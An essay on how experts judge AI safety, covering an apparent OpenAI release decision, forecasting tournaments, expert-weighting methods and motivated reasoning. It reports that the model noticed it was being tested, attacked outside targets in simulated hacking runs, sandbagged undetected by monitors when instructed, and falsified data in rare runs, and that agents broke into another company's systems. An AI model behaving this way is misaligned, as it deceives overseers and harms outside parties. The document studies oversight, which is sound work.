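# Expert judgement and motivated reasoning in the oversight of advanced AI systems

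## Who judges whether an AI system is safe, and what the judgement consists of

Overseeing an advanced AI system means deciding, on evidence, whether its developer may continue training it, use it inside the company or release it. These systems are mostly large general-purpose models from a handful of companies, among them OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. No instrument can measure their safety directly, so people have to judge it. An overseer is anyone whose assessment bears on the decision: an employee, a board member, an official, a citizen on a panel, or an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Much of what overseers contribute is expert judgement, a conclusion that a specialist draws when measurement alone does not settle the question. Many overseers also stand to gain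 or lose from the decision, which leaves room for motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

### One release, from the tests to the verdict

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the weeks before that release show most of the steps in such a decision.

The judgement starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compares twelve company safety policies, nine of which contain such thresholds. OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it brings a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A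 High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

A model can count as Critical in cybersecurity if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried about contamination (the model having seen the material in training), so they built a new test from 20 severe, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra far outdid its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In later assessments led by specialists, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. That seems a fair interpretation,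 but "many" has no numerical cutoff, so somebody had to decide that one browser, one operating system and a set of V8 flaws were enough.

The developer then reports its tests and safety findings in a system card, which it publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement, OpenAI's category for models that could speed up AI research. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how much risk its models pose and why. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release, and must explain in it whether the benefits justify the risks.

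The most demanding format is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer applies. The developer bears the burden of proof because a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues favour the method but acknowledge that critics blame it for false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that it works.

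Someone must then approve the assessment, and Anthropic has set out its process for this in writing. Its own subject experts draft the risk report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive the report and the criticism and make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in the company's governance, are told afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers "highly capable" models, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes is a very high bar, and also leaves out important information. The Trust can, however, ask for an outside review at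 any time.

Outside evaluators briefly examined Astra before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

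The verdict on Astra was a qualified yes. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited access to the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. With these measures in place, OpenAI declared that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

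### What the verdict has to answer

Judging whether an AI system is safe involves four separate questions. Is a dangerous capability absent, or present only below some level? Does the model pursue aims its developers did not intend? Do the safeguards work? Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Questions about an AI system's capabilities, aims and safeguards have true answers, even when nobody knows them, and more expertise should bring a reviewer closer to those answers. Whether the system is acceptable is a question of values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk managers in older industries separate the two kinds of question. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, and risk evaluation then compares that estimate with criteria set beforehand. Buhl and colleagues give a sample criterion, under which a system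 is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or more per year. Whether Astra would pass is a factual question, but no test comes close to being precise enough to answer it. Whether the threshold should be one in ten million or one in a million is a question of values, which a virologist is no better qualified to answer than anyone else.

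Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic no longer promises to do this unilaterally, arguing that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the field to careless ones. Two reviewers with identical beliefs about a model could now reach opposite verdicts because one measures its risk against zero and the other against a world that already contains the competitors' models.

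In practice, the two kinds of question are mixed together. "Sufficiently minimize" combines an estimate of the risk with a tolerance for it, without separating the two. When a specialist calls a model safe enough, the listener cannot tell how much of that judgement rests on knowledge of the model and how much on the specialist's own tolerance for risk.

### Why tests leave the factual questions open

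The Astra documents give several reasons to doubt that better measurement has yet replaced judgement on the factual questions.

When a model scores 100% on a test, evaluators can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the hardest question requires. On biology, OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known weapon. Three results were above the warning line, and OpenAI suspects that two of those tests are no longer informative. Even a test that is still informative needs interpreting. One of the four has 60 questions on laboratory know-how and a warning line of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting each refusal as a correct answer, on the theory that Astra knew the answer and withheld it, raises the score to 90%. OpenAI chose this more cautious reading, though a company could also have defended using the lower score.

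Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo found mentions of a possible test in Astra's written reasoning in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

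A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked outside targets. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the setting was fake. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the setting is fake, the 60 runs exaggerate the danger, but the Institute could not yet tell whether this was so. Counting only the runs in which the model mentions a test does not help, because a model can notice a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found Astra much better than its predecessor at controlling what its visible reasoning contains. When OpenAI's researchers instructed it to underperform and hide it, the monitors mostly missed it, and the researchers wrote that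 if the model tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because the model was following instructions, the result does not show that it tends to underperform deliberately, but the ability to do so undetected weakens verdicts that rest on a low score, such as the one on self-improvement.

Small samples can easily miss rare failures. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983 multiplied by itself a hundred times). A rule of thumb is that after *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so a rate of 0.6% is still possible after 500 clean runs. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own engineers with Astra in place of the original model,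 and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of 0.063% is low, but it would mean about 600 flags per million tasks if it carried over to other users, which OpenAI warns it may not.

The tests still have some value. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol held up when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks for some long-term goal. He also thinks it is very difficult to get results that mean much outside the test setting. Both points seem right, and overseers have to decide how far each result applies beyond the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment results to say more about their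 limits.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory began with radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft, and psychologists later adopted it. It distinguishes two things that people often confuse when arguing about AI safety: sensitivity, which is how well the evidence separates dangerous systems from safe ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence an overseer needs before raising an alarm.

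Suppose an overseer reduces everything known about a system to a single score, where a higher score looks worse. This is a simplification, because overseers don't really work this way and "dangerous" is not a yes-or-no property. The scores of safe systems follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of dangerous systems follow the same curve centred on 1.5, written N(1.5,1). The distance between the two means is the sensitivity, *d′*. The overseer flags every system that scores above a criterion *c*, and so catches a share Φ(*d′* − *c*) of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a share Φ(−*c*) of safe ones, where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

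| Separation (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 77% | 60% |

A criterion of 0.75 is neutral because it sits halfway between the averages, which makes both kinds of error equally common. If the overseer raises it to 1.5, false alarms become rare but half of the dangerous systems get through, even though the evidence is the same. If poor information cuts the separation between the averages to 0.5, even a neutral overseer catches only 60% of dangerous systems. To get back to 77%, the overseer would have to flag most of the safe systems as well.

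The best criterion depends on how common dangerous systems are and how bad each error is. It is *c* = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*, where β is the share of safe systems times the harm of a false alarm, divided by the share of dangerous systems times the harm of a miss. If one system in twenty is dangerous, a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and *d′* is 1.5, the best criterion is about −0.36, and the overseer should flag 64% of safe systems in order to catch 97% of dangerous ones. These inputs are invented. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is the question of values raised earlier, and it legitimately enters the decision in setting the criterion.

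Incentives also act mostly on the criterion. A false alarm delays a developer's product and helps its competitors, while much of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company. An employee worried about delays can ask for slightly more proof of danger each time, and so drift from 0.75 towards 1.5 without misreading any result. Incentives can affect the evidence as well. A company that gives its evaluators only four days reduces the separation between safe and dangerous systems in the test results, however honest the evaluators are. Changing how reviewers are paid does not improve a saturated test, and a better test does not by itself change anyone's criterion. A single missed danger cannot show whether the criterion or the evidence was at fault, which takes both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over many cases.

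### What would make a verdict reliable

A reliable overseer gives correct verdicts, and another competent overseer with the same evidence would reach them too. Bias and noise both make verdicts less reliable. Bias is error in a consistent direction across judgements, as when a whole safety team underestimates the risks of its own company's models. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as when the verdict depends on which reviewer is assigned the case. For numerical estimates, the average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance of the noise.

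In signal-detection terms, a leaning towards "safe" acts like a raised criterion, while noise reduces sensitivity. If each reviewer's private scatter is as large as the spread among the systems themselves, an effective separation of 1.5 falls to about 1.06, and a reviewer with no leaning catches 70% of unsafe systems instead of 77%. Averaging several reviewers who work independently recovers most of that loss but does not reduce a bias they share. For the same reason, agreement between panels is necessary but is weak evidence that they are right. Two panels that rely on the same saturated benchmark will agree with each other and make the same errors.

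Overseers who state probabilities can also be assessed for calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If an overseer is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is different from sensitivity. An overseer who knows only that 5% of systems are dangerous, and gives every system a 5% chance of being dangerous, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the dangerous systems from the safe ones. Checking calibration requires stated probabilities and enough outcomes to compare them with. The standard "sufficiently minimize the risk" contains no probability, so no outcome short of disaster could count against a judgement that it has been met.

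## How accurate expert judgement is when feedback is scarce

Specialists in some fields become very good at judgements they can't fully explain, while those in others stay overconfident for their whole careers. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace the difference to two conditions. The environment has to be regular, meaning that cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition worked and Kahneman had spent decades documenting intuition that failed.

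Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who reviewed past cases with them identified the cues, a few of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, because any public information that predicted a share's performance would already be in its price. Regularity doesn't require certainty, so a good poker player can learn which bets are favourable despite losing many hands.

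Experts can't tell from how confident they feel whether they are in a situation where their judgement is reliable. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together, regardless of their quality, so flimsy and redundant evidence produces overconfident judgements. An overseer who reads matching results from five benchmarks built from similar material risks the same overconfidence.

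An expert's skill also varies between tasks within the same field. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, do well with hard data such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. The judgement of AI safety experts therefore has to be assessed task by task rather than in general.

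### AI safety tasks against the two conditions

Someone who tries to bypass a model's safeguards by prompting it finds out within minutes whether the attempt worked, and can make hundreds more attempts the same week. These conditions are close to ideal for learning, so a tester's hunch about where the safeguards are weak probably deserves a good deal of trust, at least for models similar to the ones the tester has practised on. The same applies to judgements about whether a piece of attack code will run.

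Overseers get far worse feedback when they judge whether a model's help to novices will lead to more real attacks. Biological attacks are very rare and have many causes, so an overseer might wait years to learn anything. Meanwhile, developers replace their models every few months, so cues learned from one generation may not apply to the next.

Judging a model's aims could be even worse, because here the feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for this, and illustrate it with an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease and made his hunches seem correct. A developer might make a similar mistake by training a model until the monitor stops flagging it. The lack of flags would seem to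 confirm that the model's aims are good, but the model may only have learned what the monitor catches.

Overseers rarely find out when a release decision was wrong. If they block a safe system, nobody learns that it was safe, and if they approve a dangerous one, it will probably still not cause a disaster. Suppose an overseer approves ten systems, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. There is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them does, and the overseer would then reasonably but wrongly trust their own experience.

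Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) read the same research more optimistically in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They say that medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment arguably contain tasks that meet the two conditions, and that experts in those fields should therefore set the standard for judging AI output. Most of the team work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have a stake in the answer. Intelligence analysts are also an odd choice, since an earlier review that Kahneman and Klein rely on listed them among the professionals who perform poorly.

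After interviewing specialists and writing down explicit standards, they had two independent experts rate AI answers about the news. On neutrality, the experts' agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent agreement, and it suggests that written standards limit noise. But it is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because no later event could prove both experts wrong about neutrality.

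In other fields, formulas often outperform experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between professional judgement and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which the rules did better in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since a formula gives the same answer when given the same case twice. But building a formula requires a set of similar cases with a measurable outcome, and none exists for catastrophic AI failures. Formulas could help with narrower questions, such as how many of a monitor's flags turn out to be real.

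### Political experts and the Brier score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In results published in 2005, he found that they did no better than attentive newspaper readers on long-term political questions. Kahneman and Klein take this to mean that the task itself is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

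Later tournaments gave more encouraging results for short-range forecasts. From 2011 a US intelligence research agency ran a competition on geopolitical questions, most of which resolved within about a year. Tetlock's team found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, did much better than others and kept their lead from one year to the next. Training in probability, working in teams and averaging many forecasts all improved accuracy. These forecasters had a steady supply of scored predictions, which the experts in the earlier study mostly lacked.

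The usual score is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles every number.) Forecasters minimise their expected score by stating what they really believe, which is the main reason for squaring the error.

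In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the specialists' was 0.835. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One miss doesn't prove much, though, because an event that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in every 43 such questions.

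The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, an overseer who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.00000001. The estimates differ a hundredfold, which could easily decide whether a system is acceptable, but no realistic number of questions would be enough to tell the two forecasters apart. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to a subject with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy.

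### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe of any kind, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI. AI specialists gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

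Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's view. They point out that this would be puzzling if the participants were sifting evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when they could not be proved wrong for a long time. Two further results fit that explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

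The format may also be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written threads, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has a long-standing interest in AI risk, so the 3% may not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

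By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
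| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four rows are not fully independent, because they all depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, and anyone who misjudged that trend would have missed all four.

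Like the AI experts, experts on climate technology were more optimistic about their field than the superforecasters were, but in their case the optimism made their forecasts less accurate. I therefore hesitate to conclude that the AI experts simply understood their field better.

The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may just expect faster progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

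The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. However, neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

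The most awkward result for overseers is that accuracy on the short-term questions had practically no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives overseers little reason to trust one side's views on long-term risk over the other's.

A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If each group's risk were spread evenly over the remaining decades, ten years without a catastrophe should shift the odds between the two views by only about 3%. Because waiting would settle the disagreement so slowly, the participants looked for events resolving by 2030 that would change their minds.

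### Biosecurity experts and a virology test

In 2025 the Institute also published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for which it surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the Institute asked them to suppose that an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

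Most of the experts thought that such a system would not arrive until after 2030. The Institute ran the test with SecureBio, which wrote it, and found that OpenAI's o3 was already at that level in the spring of 2025. The experts had again underestimated AI, this time on a capability that already existed or was months away.

By their own reasoning, the experts should then have raised their estimate to 1.5%, five times the baseline. The result shows that they misjudged how soon a model would pass the test, but not whether they were right that passing it would raise the risk of an epidemic that much. An overseer needs the judgement about risk more than the one about timing, but there is no feedback on it.

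### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known experiment on judging AI's practical usefulness found an error in the opposite direction. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR. Each worked on a large, mature software project, and on average they had five years' experience with their projects. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

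| Effect of allowing AI on completion time | |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | −24% |
| Estimated by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but all of it is a slowdown, and every forecast was for a speedup. The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, so lack of effort is probably not the main reason they were wrong.

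The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their time forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, which makes this a clear case of fractionated expertise. A lack of feedback probably explains much of the error. A developer does each task once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Many had used these tools for dozens or hundreds of hours without that comparison.

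Becker and colleagues stress that sixteen developers working on unusually demanding projects are a narrow basis for general conclusions. They expected AI to help more in small or unfamiliar projects and better tools to change the result. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who returned from the original study and 4% less among the new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero.

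METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI probably does speed such developers up now, but the experiment can no longer measure by how much because the people with the most to gain have left it.

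METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year about how AI affected their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. This matters for oversight because Anthropic has included similar staff surveys in its system cards as evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

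Experts have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise and, at least once, overestimated how much a particular AI would help people with their actual work. One possible explanation is that experts err partly in inferring usefulness from test scores, but this is a guess because the findings involve different people, years and questions. An overseer can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that experts always underestimate AI, and has to check whether an expert is forecasting test scores or usefulness at work.

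### Weighting experts by their record

Structured elicitation is a family of methods for getting numerical estimates from experts when measurements are unavailable. Answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers would probably vary less with the wording, because they have thought about the question before, but nobody has shown how much less.

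The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known scheme for deciding which experts' estimates should count, and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his "classical model", experts first answer seed questions from their field. The organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

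Calibration measures how well the observed shares *s* match the expected shares *p*. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, found by comparing 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*), where *N* is the number of seed questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It ranges from 0 (a very poor match) to 1 (a good match). Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. It is the average of Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), where *rᵢ* is the share of the whole plausible range that interval *i* takes up. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, but is zero if calibration is below a cutoff.

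This example uses three invented experts, ten seed questions and a cutoff of 0.05. The last column shows each expert's answer to the question of interest, such as the chance that a new model would double the number of successful cyberattacks.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight | Chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 79% | 10% |
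| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Chloe | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 21% | 30% |

Ben gives narrow ranges, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them when only one should, so his weight is zero. Chloe's ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth, so she is fairly well calibrated but not very helpful. A plain average of the three forecasts gives a 33% chance of doubling. The weighted average is 0.79 × 10% + 0.21 × 30%, or about 14%.

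A fair test of performance weights has to use questions that played no part in setting them. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) repeatedly sets the weights on 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 professional studies and tests them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a combined score. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights did better on calibration alone. Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) leaves out one seed question at a time in 14 earlier studies and finds that performance weights won in only 9, which could easily be luck. Defenders of Cooke's method object that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights.

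Ten seed questions are also very few. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so even perfectly calibrated experts will get scores scattered between 0 and 1, and one may get several times the weight of another by luck. The method seems more dependable for screening out people like Ben than for measuring small differences like those between Ana and Chloe.

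With AI, the harder problem is finding seed questions that resemble the question of catastrophic risk. Questions about next month's benchmark scores are easy to write, but in the tournament, short-term accuracy showed no link to long-term views on risk. Weights based on such questions may therefore not indicate who is right about catastrophe.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Several researchers have nonetheless begun to use expert elicitation to estimate risk from test results. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, describes a pilot that used Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems. Experts looked at tasks from Cybench and estimated probabilities in a cyberattack scenario, given that a model could solve those tasks. The team call the approach promising and present it as an early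 step.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI at a given benchmark level would change the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts through a Delphi process, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Others came from language models acting as experts. A simulation then draws many random values from the estimates and combines them into a distribution of harm.

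Breaking the question into parts lets two overseers who disagree about the total see whether they differ over the number of attackers or the success rate, and police or insurance data may eventually settle some of the parts. But errors in the parts multiply. If each of four factors could be off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If the experts all err in the same direction on every factor, it is off by a factor of sixteen. The simulated experts are unlikely to correct a shared bias, since they learned from much the same literature as the human ones.

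No one has yet been able to compare these estimates of harm with what happened. Until someone does, the estimates are probably most useful for comparing one model or safeguard with another, where a shared error partly cancels out. Using them to apply an absolute limit, such as one in ten million per year, would require far more precision than any expert in these studies has shown.

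## How incentives change what honest people conclude

Estimates of harm from AI get so little feedback that not much stops an estimator's own wishes from affecting them. People usually think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie about what they know, but it can also influence a reviewer who is still working out what to believe. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this influence on belief "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

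### From a wish to a conclusion

The most influential account of the process is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Someone with a directional goal still tries to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt the conclusion they want only if they find one.

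Suppose an engineer has spent a year on a model, hopes it is safe, and is now reading its test results. Because of that hope, she remembers a past alarm that turned out to be a software bug more readily than one that was real. Kunda and her colleagues found similar selective memory in experiments where they led people to see either introversion or extraversion as desirable. Those who thought well of introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster.

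Her hope also affects how strictly she tests each result. She looks for a flaw in the test when a score is alarming, but not when it is reassuring. Because of that hope, she is also likely to stop soon after she has put together a good case for release. This last point owes more to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski than to Kunda. In his model, people with different goals reason in much the same way but stop at different times. Kunda accepts that goals can lengthen or shorten the search but thinks they also change which beliefs and rules people use. Kunda's review mostly leaves out how people choose which outside information to look at. Overseers make that choice when, for instance, they decide whether to order another test, and the same hope could easily affect it.

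People can't believe whatever they like, though. In one experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but they still opposed it. The engineer can probably talk herself from "borderline" to "fine", but probably not from "obviously dangerous". Vague standards, such as "sufficiently minimize the risk", make it easier for her to reach the conclusion she prefers. People are more likely to call themselves above average on loosely defined traits, such as sensitivity, than on precise ones. They become less likely to do so when a researcher gives them a specific definition.

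The engineer isn't lying, because she believes her conclusion. She also isn't simply showing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning often push in the same direction, because people tend to believe what they would like to be true. But if an overseer suspects that a model is dangerous and hopes that it isn't, confirmation bias would make her overrate the warning signs, while motivated reasoning would make her underrate them.

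In the 1970s, critics argued that prior expectations alone could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Kunda's reply draws on experiments in which people act against their own views and then shift those views to match what they did. The shift depends on arousal and disappears when people can attribute that arousal to another cause. If people were only inferring their views from their behaviour, arousal shouldn't affect the result.

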